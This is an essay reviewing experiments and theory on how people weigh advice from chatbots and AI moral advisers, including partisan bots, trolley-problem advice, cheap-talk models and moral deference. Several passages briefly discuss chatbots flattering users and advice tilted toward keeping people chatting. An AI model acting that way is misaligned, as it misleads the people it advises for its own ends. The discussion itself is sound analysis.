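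The two studies also made different comparisons. He and colleagues compared two openly partisan bots, one on the user's side and one on the other side, while DiGiuseppe and Robison compared an opposed bot with an unlabelled one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unlabelled bot that seems neutral raises trust in a true headline by 1.0 point, a bot on the user's side by 0.8 and an opposed bot by 0.7. The first comparison would show a gap of 0.1 and the second a gap of 0.3. An experiment with all three kinds of bot could test whether people trust a chatbot less when it takes sides, even if it takes theirs.

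### Do people still think machines are neutral?

He and colleagues suggest that politics mattered so little because people tend to see machines as objective, a shortcut psychologists call the machine heuristic. Someone who relies on it might notice that a bot quotes Breitbart but still assume that its verdict comes from calculation rather than party loyalty, as the unique-agent hypothesis would allow. Earlier experiments cited by Lira Luttges and colleagues fit this idea, since people saw AI sources as less biased than human ones and were more open to opposing views from them.

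He and colleagues didn't measure this belief, and more recent evidence suggests it may be weakening. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some participants knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot's underlying instructions were the same in both groups.

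Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they believed it was a person, although the researchers had expected the AI label to help. People who knew it was an AI also saw it as less neutral. In a mediation analysis, this difference in perceived neutrality accounted for about two-thirds of the human label's advantage. The estimate has the same weakness as the one in the blap experiment, because Ballot and colleagues didn't manipulate how neutral the chatbot seemed. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This may have left a more trusting group under that label, although the two groups started out about equally confident in the conspiracy theory.

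An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues used almost the same method on a wider range of conspiracy theories and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues think people may be warier of AI on health questions, or may have become warier of it in general after disappointing experiences with chatbots and a lot of bad press.

Neutrality therefore seems to help a chatbot persuade people, but people don't automatically see chatbots as neutral, and they may be learning to see them as taking a political side. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 language models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. When DiGiuseppe and Robison gave no warning, Republicans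 were also more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, so a warning about left-wing bias may only have confirmed what many Republicans already suspected.

### Bots that speak for a party

A chatbot can also present itself as a member of a party. In principle, this should be the clearest test of political similarity, because the experimenter can vary the bot's party separately from its opinion. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each participant chose a political issue, stated a position on it, and then talked to a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

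Unexpected agreement or disagreement changed how participants saw the parties. After a member of the other party agreed with them, participants felt about 4 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale than those who had heard agreement from a member of their own party. They also thought its supporters' views on the issue were 11 points closer to their own. After a member of their own party disagreed with them, participants felt about 2 points colder towards their own party and thought its supporters' views were 5 points further away.

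Participants' own positions on the issue did not reliably change in either case. If shared politics makes arguments more convincing, an objection from a bot on their own side should have had the best chance of persuading them, but there was no sign that it did. The conversations lasted no more than four exchanges, and participants had picked issues they cared about. They also found the surprising conversations less satisfying. Only one effect remained in a follow-up survey at least a month later. People whose own party's bot had disagreed with them still thought their party's supporters were further from their view.

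*Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 3,231 people in the US and the UK. People became more open to other views when counterarguments used evidence instead of emotion and when the tone was respectful. It made no significant difference whether the counterarguments came from a supporter of their own party or the other one.

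Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether people would learn from a bot that spoke for the other party. They had 500 Democrats and Republicans spend ten minutes asking such a bot what people in its party think about environmental policy. Afterwards, participants' estimates of the other party's attitudes were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt about 4 points warmer towards that party.

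The bots represented their parties poorly, though. The Republican bot scored 3.1 on concern about the environment, below the real Republican average of 3.7, and the Democratic bot scored 4.6, above the real Democratic average of 4.1. Democrats still learned a lot because their own picture of Republicans was even less accurate than the bot. Republicans already had a fairly accurate picture of Democrats and learned less.

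In another of the team's experiments, people chose between having a real conversation with someone from the other party and reflecting on their own death. Of those who had first talked to a chatbot from that party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. In a final experiment, with Democrats only, most of the added warmth was gone within a week.

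People in these experiments believed what a chatbot told them about the views of millions of Republicans or Democrats, although it belonged to neither party. Being on the other side may even have made it more believable, since a Republican is an obvious person to ask about Republicans. The parent deciding about a promotion, however, wants advice. A chatbot that speaks for career-minded people could accurately describe how they see the choice, and the parent could believe the description but give no weight to the chatbot's recommendation.

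## How much does the quality of AI moral advice affect its acceptance?

In experiments, AI recommendations on moral questions have changed people's answers about as much without arguments as with sensible ones. If people accepted moral advice because it was sound, good reasons should persuade them more than weak reasons or none. People do notice when the arguments are absurd. They often say they trust AI less than human experts on moral questions, but this has had little visible effect on whether they follow its advice.

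### Both sides of the trolley problem

The earliest evidence dates from December 2022, in ChatGPT's first weeks. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They changed only the wording of the question, but ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. Sound advice doesn't change with the wording of the question, so this advice was unsound whichever answer was better.

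The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people normally object to pushing him. In the experiment, most approved of pushing him if the advice had favoured it, and most disapproved if the advice had opposed it, even when they knew the adviser was ChatGPT.

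Participants underestimated this influence. In Krügel and colleagues' study, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made alone still depended on which advice they had seen, in most comparisons about as much as their actual judgements did. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgements without advice.

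The same team (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) then tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for this effect in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They gave 1,269 people the bridge problem. Some saw ChatGPT's recommendation with its argument, and others saw only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor". The table shows how many people thought it right to push the stranger.

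| Adviser | Argument included | Approval after advice to push | Approval after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they were not reliably more likely to follow it. *Justification optional* (2026), the published version of the study, suggests that people may take advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

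Both experiments may exaggerate the influence of the advice, because the researchers excluded everyone who couldn't say afterwards what it was and who had given it. In the first experiment, this removed 59% of participants. People who have forgotten the advice may assume that it matched their own judgement. Suppose that 40% of people approve of pushing the stranger whatever anyone tells them, and that half of all participants forget the advice and assume it matched their view. Excluding those who guessed wrong would leave 57% approval in the group advised to push and 25% in the group advised not to, even though the advice had no effect. The actual figures for ChatGPT in the first experiment were 63% and 25%.

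The effect may still be real, since later experiments without this exclusion have also found that AI advice changes people's answers. According to Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. Few people need advice about that problem, and more recent experiments use ones that someone might really ask a chatbot about.

### Being convinced and deferring

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes two ways of following advice. People are convinced when they consider the reasons for themselves and find them good. They defer when they treat the recommendation itself as a reason to change their mind, for example because the adviser seems reliable.

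Suppose a chatbot points out to a parent that taking a promotion would mean missing the children's bedtime three nights a week. If the parent hadn't thought of this and turns the job down because of it, they are convinced by the reason itself, and the chatbot's trustworthiness hardly matters. If they turn it down because the chatbot usually gives good advice, they are deferring to it. Most real decisions probably involve some of both.

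Many philosophers object to deferring on moral questions. The difference between deferring to advice and weighing the reasons for it also matters for experiments, because only someone who is weighing the reasons should respond to how good they are. Shared values could lead people to do either. A parent who puts family first may find a chatbot's point about bedtime convincing because of those values, or may defer to the chatbot because it seems to share them.

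### An uncle, a laptop and a useless chatbot

In the first of their three studies, Landes and colleagues gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns they could get $300 for it online. The language model GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice in favour of each option. Each participant saw only altruistic advice, such as keeping the promise, or only self-interested advice, such as taking the extra $100. The researchers said the advice came from either ChatGPT or Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD.

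Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Those who read self-interested advice answered about 13 points lower than those who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was altruistic, more trustworthy. But attributing the advice to him made no detectable difference to their answers.

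This is a weak test because the sample was small. Based on the reported figures, the difference between the two advisers' influence has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

The second study, with 490 people, was more precise. Participants first gave their view on the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Finally, everyone saw a piece of advice from the first study, presented as AdviceAI's, and answered the original dilemma again.

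After two questions, participants rated the useless version's quality 71 points lower than the useful version's on a 100-point scale, a gap of more than three standard deviations. Even so, its altruistic advice then moved their answers up by about 11 points, and its self-interested advice moved them down by about 18. For the useful version, the shifts were 6 and 18 points. The useless version's poor record therefore didn't make it less persuasive, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about a fifth of its influence.

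Some participants may have concluded that the useless version had improved. Their average rating of its quality rose from −33 to about 1 after the final advice, still 30 points below the useful version. They also said they were much less willing to follow its advice, although they had just moved as far towards it as the other group had towards the useful version. Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas from the original six partly because the advice had worked on them before, so the sizes of the shifts should be treated with some caution.

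### Good reasons, no reasons and sentient laptops

The second study shows that participants weren't deferring to AdviceAI because of its record. They may have found its final arguments convincing, or they may have deferred to any advice that looked acceptable at the time. In the third study, Landes and colleagues tried to separate these by changing the arguments. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received self-interested advice, which came in three forms:

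- The original arguments, for example that the extra money could pay for education.
- The recommendation alone, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the text equally long.
- Absurd arguments, for example that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, or that aliens may abduct the seller as a reward.

The recommendation alone moved answers 7 points towards self-interest. The original arguments didn't do reliably better, though the reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points, so the arguments may have helped a little. After the absurd arguments, answers moved 7 points in the opposite direction. The researchers hadn't predicted this backfire and advise caution in interpreting it, but it suggests that people were reading the advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer to an AI one answer at a time, and defer as long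 as the answer seems good enough.

The study may underestimate how much good reasons increase acceptance, because the reasons it used weren't very good. In the first study, participants had rated the quality of the self-interested advice at an average of only 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. People already know why $300 is better than $200, so a chatbot's explanation adds little. A chatbot that tells the parent about a legal right to flexible hours might be much more persuasive than one that only recommends taking the job, and this experiment can't rule that out.

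Equal persuasion also doesn't prove that people were deferring. Someone who reads a bare recommendation to sell online may think again and be convinced by reasons they think of themselves. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the 7-point shift could have come from second thoughts about the uncle.

Participants' own accounts don't settle the matter because, as in the trolley experiment, people seem to know little about what changed their minds. Those who read the original arguments were more likely than the others to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their views hadn't moved reliably further than those of people who saw no arguments.

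### ChatGPT against a newspaper ethicist

People rate the quality of AI moral advice highly when they compare two complete answers to the same question. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested GPT-4 against the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate and had it answer 20 questions from the column.

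In a pilot study with laypeople, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, raters who didn't know the source found GPT-4's answer about as useful as the other answer. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among laypeople, at 60%. The experts chose GPT-4 in 56% of cases, but there were too few of them to establish a preference. Rating advice as useful doesn't show that it is sound, though moral experts should be better than most people at spotting a bad argument.

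In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five of the questions. One group saw no advice and said whether they would rather hear from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27% of the questions. A second group read both answers, knowing which came from the AI, and found the AI's more useful 47% of the time. A third group read the same answers without knowing the sources and found the AI's more useful 54% of the time.

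Preference for the AI's advice nearly doubled when people saw good advice from it. Some of that increase may come from a change of question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, because the first group chose a source and the others compared two texts. The last two groups answered the same question, and disclosing the source lowered preference for the AI's advice by about 7 percentage points. The experiment measured only preference, and participants had no judgement of their own to revise, so it can't show whether disclosure makes people less likely to act on the advice.

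On four of the 20 questions, people liked the AI less once they had read its answer. These questions were less emotional than the rest, such as whether to move other people's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract. If people are persuaded mostly by the recommendation, as in the laptop experiment, an adviser who avoids giving one will be at a disadvantage, but four questions are too few to be confident about this.

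*A moral Turing test* found that people also agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had actually written them. This may reflect a bias against AI, or people may have assumed that a human wrote the arguments they liked.

### What people say and what they do

Aversion to AI is more obvious when researchers ask about trust. In the first of four studies in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), 1,008 people in the UK judged life-and-death dilemmas and then read a recommendation from a human or AI adviser. Both kinds of adviser made the same recommendations, but participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would put more blame on someone who followed its advice.

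Trust also depended on what the adviser recommended. Utilitarian advisers favoured killing one person to save several. Participants trusted them less when the killing was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group in hiding. Participants trusted the advisers more when the death was only a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas into a room with fewer people, but most also agreed with the advisers in those cases. Once Myers and Everett accounted for agreement, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

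The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary of all four studies, reports similar distrust of advisers who put the welfare of many strangers above that of people closer to home. It also reports that people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans. People could therefore trust an AI somewhat less even before it gives any advice.

Whether participants agreed with the advice predicted their trust much more strongly than whether the adviser was human. The more they agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again on other moral problems, but agreeing with an AI didn't give them the same confidence. They seemed to regard its good advice as luck. Expecting future agreement is close to perceived value similarity, since someone who shares your values should also agree with you on new questions. The participants didn't judge the dilemmas again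 after hearing the advice, so the study can't show whether distrust made them less likely to follow it.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) recorded changes in judgement. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command exercises, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then imagined a war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing only soldiers would mean about six million deaths, and sacrificing only civilians about four million.

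The assistant first recommended minimizing total deaths. In response, 49% of cadets with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one changed their answers. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again. Just over half of the 30 ended up with their original answers.

Some cadets gave the robot no credit even when it agreed with them. One accepted that its suggestion was probably based on decent information but didn't "completely trust the moral reasoning of the AI system." One cadet called the human an idiot, but cadets were less likely to question whether he could reason about morality at all.

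The human group had only 21 cadets, so the matching percentages don't prove that the two assistants had equal influence. The advice about civilians always came second, and it was closer to what most cadets had wanted at the start, so many may have welcomed an excuse to return to their first answer.

The donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found the opposite result for trust but a similar one for behaviour. Participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated ChatGPT-5.5 more than 0.9 standard deviations higher than human advisers on rationality and trustworthiness, and 0.63 higher on sycophancy. They also found its advice more convincing.

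The AI probably came out ahead this time because the human advisers were other participants, rather than a philosopher or a trained expert as in the earlier experiments. These participants wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525. ChatGPT also stated facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendations much more often than they did.

None of this clearly affected how much people donated. Donations averaged £25.80 after a conversation with ChatGPT, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 without advice. Chance could explain these differences, although the reported statistics are also compatible with ChatGPT reducing donations by as much as £10. People also did not reliably change their planned donation more when the adviser justified the recommendation. This comparison is only correlational because advisers chose when to give reasons, but it is consistent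 with the experiments on bare recommendations.

### Is there room for shared values?

If people check moral advice only for obvious nonsense, its quality can't explain much of the variation in how they respond to advice that passes this check. Whether the adviser seems to share their values might explain some of it. But people might also follow advice because they're relieved that somebody has made the choice for them, as Krügel and colleagues think, or because they're trying to do what they suppose the experimenters want. None of these studies included a question about how similar the adviser's values seemed to the participants' own.

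The donation experiment's closest measure of perceived value similarity was how far the adviser seemed to agree with the participant's initial opinion. For ChatGPT, this had a correlation of only 0.22 with trustworthiness and 0.11 with how convincing people found the advice. Agreement about one donation is much narrower than shared values, but these figures give little support to the idea that an AI is persuasive because it seems like-minded.

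The laptop experiments point weakly in the other direction. Self-interested advice moved people further than altruistic advice did, but it may have had more room to do so. Participants in the third study, who faced the same two dilemmas, started at an average of 25 on the scale from −50 to 50. If people in the second study started at about the same point, they could move 75 points towards self-interest but only 25 towards altruism. As a share of the distance available, the self-interested advice moved them by about 23% and the altruistic advice by between 25% and 46%, depending on AdviceAI's record. People may therefore have given more weight to advice that fitted their values. This is a rough calculation from averages, and it treats a mild preference for keeping a promise as evidence of what someone values.

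Many cadets who rejected the advice to minimize total deaths wrote that soldiers had signed up to fight and civilians hadn't. They understood the argument about numbers but objected that it ignored this difference. For them, the values in the advice mattered more than whether a robot or a human had given it.

Whether advice seems good enough may depend on a person's values. Everyone would find an argument about sentient laptops absurd, but an argument based on career success may seem reasonable to one parent and irrelevant to another. A parent who puts family first might accept an unexplained recommendation to turn down the promotion but demand strong reasons for taking it.

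The third laptop study gives some evidence against this. Its self-interested advice went against the way most participants leaned, which gave them good reason to examine the arguments, but the original arguments worked little better than no arguments. However, those arguments were weak, and everyone received advice in the same direction. Repeating the study with stronger arguments, and with advisers who seem to share or oppose each participant's values, would add the missing half of the two-by-two design.

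## When are shared values a good reason to accept advice?

There is a reasonable case for a parent to listen when a chatbot that seems to put family first advises turning down a promotion, though doing so may look gullible. Advice about how to live depends on what the person wants from life, and an adviser with different priorities may base the advice on those instead.

Say the promotion would improve the parent's career by 6 points and worsen family life by 5. A parent who gives family 70% of the weight should turn it down, because

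0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.7

An adviser who reverses the weights gets 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.7 and recommends taking it. The two agree about every fact, and neither has made a mistake. The adviser's recommendation could be completely sound and still be bad advice for this parent.

The adviser doesn't have to share the parent's values to use them, though. A careers adviser with no children can ask what matters to the parent and weigh the options by those priorities. The parent needs advice that serves their aims, so shared values help mainly when the parent can't be sure that an adviser with different aims will set those aims aside.

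### What an adviser with other aims can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who wants to influence the outcome. In their model, the adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't and can say anything without penalty. The decision-maker can't check the claim but knows how far the adviser's aims differ from their own.

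Suppose the parent can choose how much extra responsibility to take on at work, from 0 (none) to 1 (everything on offer). One amount is best by the parent's own values, but the parent doesn't know which and thinks every amount is equally likely. A careers adviser who is familiar with the firm knows the best amount, but would always like the parent to take on slightly more, by a fixed gap *b*. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the parent's choice and that person's ideal, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

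If *b* is 0.1, the adviser can't credibly name an exact amount. If 0.4 were best for the parent, the adviser would say 0.5. A parent who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the adviser would say 0.6, and so on until the stated amounts were uninformative.

Vague advice can remain credible because an adviser with only two things to say can exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose "take on a little" means that the best amount is below 0.3, and "take on a lot" means that it is above 0.3. The parent responds by choosing the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the best amount is 0.2, the adviser would like the parent to choose 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the adviser tells the truth.

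For this to work with more categories, an adviser exactly on the border between two of them must be indifferent about which to name. That requires each category to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width *w*, the widths of *N* categories add up to

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

and because *w* must be above zero, *N* can be no more than the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table shows what this means for the parent. The typical error is the square root of the average squared miss when the adviser conveys as much as possible.

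| Gap between their aims (*b*) | Most categories the adviser can convey | Parent's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |

With a gap of 0.25, a single category covers the whole scale, so the parent learns nothing by asking. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that, under some further assumptions, the decision-maker does better as the two parties' aims get closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such categories exist, and the theorem still holds.

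Much of the loss comes from the parent's suspicion rather than from the difference in aims. If the parent let the adviser with a gap of 0.1 decide, the outcome would always be off by 0.1, less than the typical error of 0.18 when the parent takes advice and then chooses. But few parents would hand over the decision for that reason, and outside the model they wouldn't know that the gap was only 0.1.

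That last assumption is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. The problem can arise even if the chatbot wants nothing, as long as its training tilts its advice in a consistent direction. But users rarely know the direction of the tilt, let alone its size. A chatbot could also match the parent closely on Schwartz's ten values and still give advice that leans towards whatever keeps people chatting.

An adviser's claim to share the parent's values doesn't help the parent decide whether to trust the advice, because the adviser can make that claim whether or not it is true. An adviser who wanted to push the parent into the job could just as easily say "family comes first for me too".

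The adviser's aims matter much less when the parent can check the facts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, people can learn from what an adviser leaves out. If a recruiter praises the salary and never mentions the hours, the hours are probably long. The parent can learn a lot even from a recruiter with completely different aims, as long as there is a contract to check the recruiter's claims against.

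### Why agreement can look like competence

Shared aims give the parent a reason to think an adviser is more honest, or at least more on their side, but no reason to think the adviser is more skilled. Yet people in the blap experiments rated sources with similar politics as more skilled. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) describes how something like this can be rational for news readers. A reader who can't observe an outlet's quality will reasonably think better of it when its reports fit what the reader already has grounds to believe.

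Take a user who is 80% sure of some view and asks a source about it. The source is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that might as well toss a coin. An accurate source will agree with the user if the view is true and the source gets it right, or if the view is false and the source gets it wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The coin-tosser agrees half the time. If the source agrees, the chance that it is the accurate one therefore rises from 50% to

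0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 60%

and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5), or about 34%. So it isn't foolish to think less of a source for contradicting you. But the same disagreement should also cut the user's confidence in the view from 80% to about 63%. Someone who downgrades the source and keeps the opinion intact has done half of the calculation.

The calculation also depends on the user already knowing something about the question. If the user is only 50% sure, both kinds of source agree with them half the time, so agreement is no evidence of quality. A source that agrees with everyone would have agreed whatever the user believed, so its agreement is no evidence of quality either, however sure the user is.

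Chatbots often agree with the people they talk to, so users should probably allow for flattery. If a source is equally likely to be accurate, coin-tossing or flattering, and these three kinds agree with the user 74%, 50% and 100% of the time, then the chance that a source that agrees is accurate is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5 + 1). This is 33%, about the same as before it agreed. The chance that it is a flatterer rises from 33% to 45%. Disagreement very slightly raises the chance that the source is accurate, because it rules out flattery.

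In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media outlets slant their reports towards what readers already believe in order to look like good sources. This can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of what really happened, but contested questions lack such evidence. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce slant.

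None of this excuses the participants in the blap experiments, who had seen how accurate each source was. Being liberal or conservative presumably doesn't help with a task about coloured shapes, so a source's agreement with them about the voting age gave them no further reason to trust its answers.

### People who are wrong about everything else

What to do is much less obvious when the other questions are related to the one at hand. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) begins with a case that seems to rule out favouring the like-minded. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a horse race. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should think the two of them equally likely to be right.

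If someone could reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed with a friend they considered an equally good judge, then after 100 disagreements they could conclude that the friend had made about 70 of the mistakes and was the worse judge, without ever checking who was right. Elga considers this absurd, and infers that people should give the judgement of an equal the same weight as their own, which is called the equal weight view.

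It has an exception for answers that seem insane. If two people calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably assume that the second made a mistake. Participants in the laptop experiments treated AdviceAI in much the same way when it brought up sentient laptops and alien abduction.

One objection to the equal weight view is that thoughtful people disagree about nearly every moral and political question, so anyone who followed it would have to give up almost all their convictions. Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have already discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth got most of these questions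 wrong. Ann therefore expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, even setting aside her own reasoning about it. So Ann doesn't consider Beth her equal on the subject, however clever and well informed Beth is, and doesn't have to give Beth's view equal weight.

This would justify something close to trusting advisers who share one's values, but it is hard to reconcile with the horse race example. Ann has only her own reasoning to show that Beth was wrong about souls. If she had regarded Beth as an equal when they started, the equal weight view would have required her to consider them equally likely to be right in that disagreement and in each later one, so she could never have built up a record of Beth's mistakes. The reply works only if Ann never considered Beth an equal on this family of questions. It does show that Ann can discount Beth's view without contradicting herself, but Beth can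 discount Ann's in the same way, and at least one of them is mistaken about abortion.

Elga's argument implies that people should worry most about disagreement from advisers who share their views on related questions, because these are mostly the advisers they count as equals on a contested one. Close calls may explain why participants in the kidney experiment switched more often when the similar AI disagreed, but giving its objections more weight is also roughly what Elga would recommend.

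Rini (2017) argues in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* that giving extra credit to what members of one's own party say isn't always a bad way to form beliefs. Party membership is a rough sign of someone's values, and if a person thinks their own values are broadly right, they have some reason to expect others who share them to get questions of value right more often.

Shared values seem a fair reason to accept a fellow partisan's view that a politician's remark was disgraceful or that a neglected story deserves attention, because both are partly value judgements. They are a weaker reason to accept a crime statistic from the same person. Parties also bundle together opinions that have little to do with each other. If Ann and a friend agree about abortion, she might be able to infer something about how the friend will judge the treatment of dying infants, but very little about whether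 tax cuts pay for themselves.

### Islands where only experts can find experts

Ann and Beth can't settle which of them is the better judge because morality has no equivalent of an eye test. Nguyen (2018), in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognise an expert. Most subjects aren't like this. Someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic fixed the car. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. Morality seems to offer no such test, either directly or through another subject that relies on it, and Nguyen considers it one of the most likely cognitive islands.

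The parent can perhaps check only part of the advice about the promotion independently of their own values. They will learn within months whether the hours were as promised. But they will judge whether it was the right choice with the same values that went into the decision, or with new ones that the job has helped to form.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral advice is useless, because only people who need no advice could identify a good adviser. Nguyen thinks this goes too far, because hardly anyone is a complete beginner in morality, and partial experts can get help from others. In one of Nguyen's examples, a teacher has to decide quickly whether to report a student for plagiarism. The teacher asks Samantha, who usually reaches the same conclusions as the teacher but in moments instead of weeks. In another, someone who knows they are often insensitive about race asks Jed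 about a Halloween costume, trusting him because his judgement has seemed good on other moral matters. In both cases, agreement is a sensible first test of an adviser.

Disagreement can also give someone a reason to trust an adviser. In a third example, an academic adviser named Scott keeps challenging the narrator's considered opinions with new arguments. The narrator usually ends up persuaded and comes to see the old opinions as naive. This is a reason to think Scott is the better judge, and the narrator could not have found it by counting how often they agreed.

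All these tests still rely on the person's own moral sense, so they are only as good as that sense. Someone with badly mistaken values will choose advisers who confirm those values, and then trust both the advisers and the values more. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor looking for comfort.

The earlier arithmetic shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a user holds ten separate opinions, is 80% sure of each, and is wrong about all ten. If the user follows the rules correctly, they will be 98% sure that a source sharing all ten mistakes is the accurate kind. They will put the chance below 1% for a source that is right about nine of the ten, because it agrees with them only once.

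Nguyen considers a radical solution, which is to let everyone have some influence instead of choosing whom to listen to. In the computer models Nguyen cites, this helped only if people's confidence rose with the accuracy of their beliefs, which is a demanding condition. Otherwise, it spread the most entrenched beliefs.

### Making up one's own mind

Even a parent with an excellent adviser might be wrong to do as they were told. Alison Hills made a well-known case against moral deference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She objects to deferring to what she calls pure moral testimony in *Moral Testimony* (2013), a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". She does not object to asking whether animals can suffer, or to taking moral advice and thinking critically about it.

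Hills thinks that what matters in morality is understanding why something is right, and that this understanding is a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, give it in their own words, work out the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. These abilities take practice, and an adviser can't usually pass them on by giving the answer. A shopkeeper who gives customers the right change only because someone told him it was right has done the right thing, but on Hills's account he deserves no moral credit, since he didn't act for the reasons that make it right. *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* describes a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in a passage that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes.

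Shared values don't answer this objection. A chatbot with the parent's exact values could say "turn it down" and leave the parent no better prepared for next month, when the firm offers a smaller job with weekend travel. An argument from the parent's values is more useful, because the parent can follow it and apply it again. So if Hills is right, reason alignment matters more to the parent than decision alignment.

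This may not be a strong reason to avoid deferring. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, accepts that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but denies that they would understand any more by ignoring it. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* allows for a similar position, in which deferring might almost always be the right choice for someone who can't find the answer another way without substantial drawbacks, even though it would have been better to find it without deferring.

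Hills says that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and she allows exceptions for children and for adults whose judgement is too biased or flawed. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that her definition of understanding is too narrow and can't explain why first-hand experience matters. For example, a parent who has already missed a school play for a meeting may know something about this promotion that no list of reasons would teach them.

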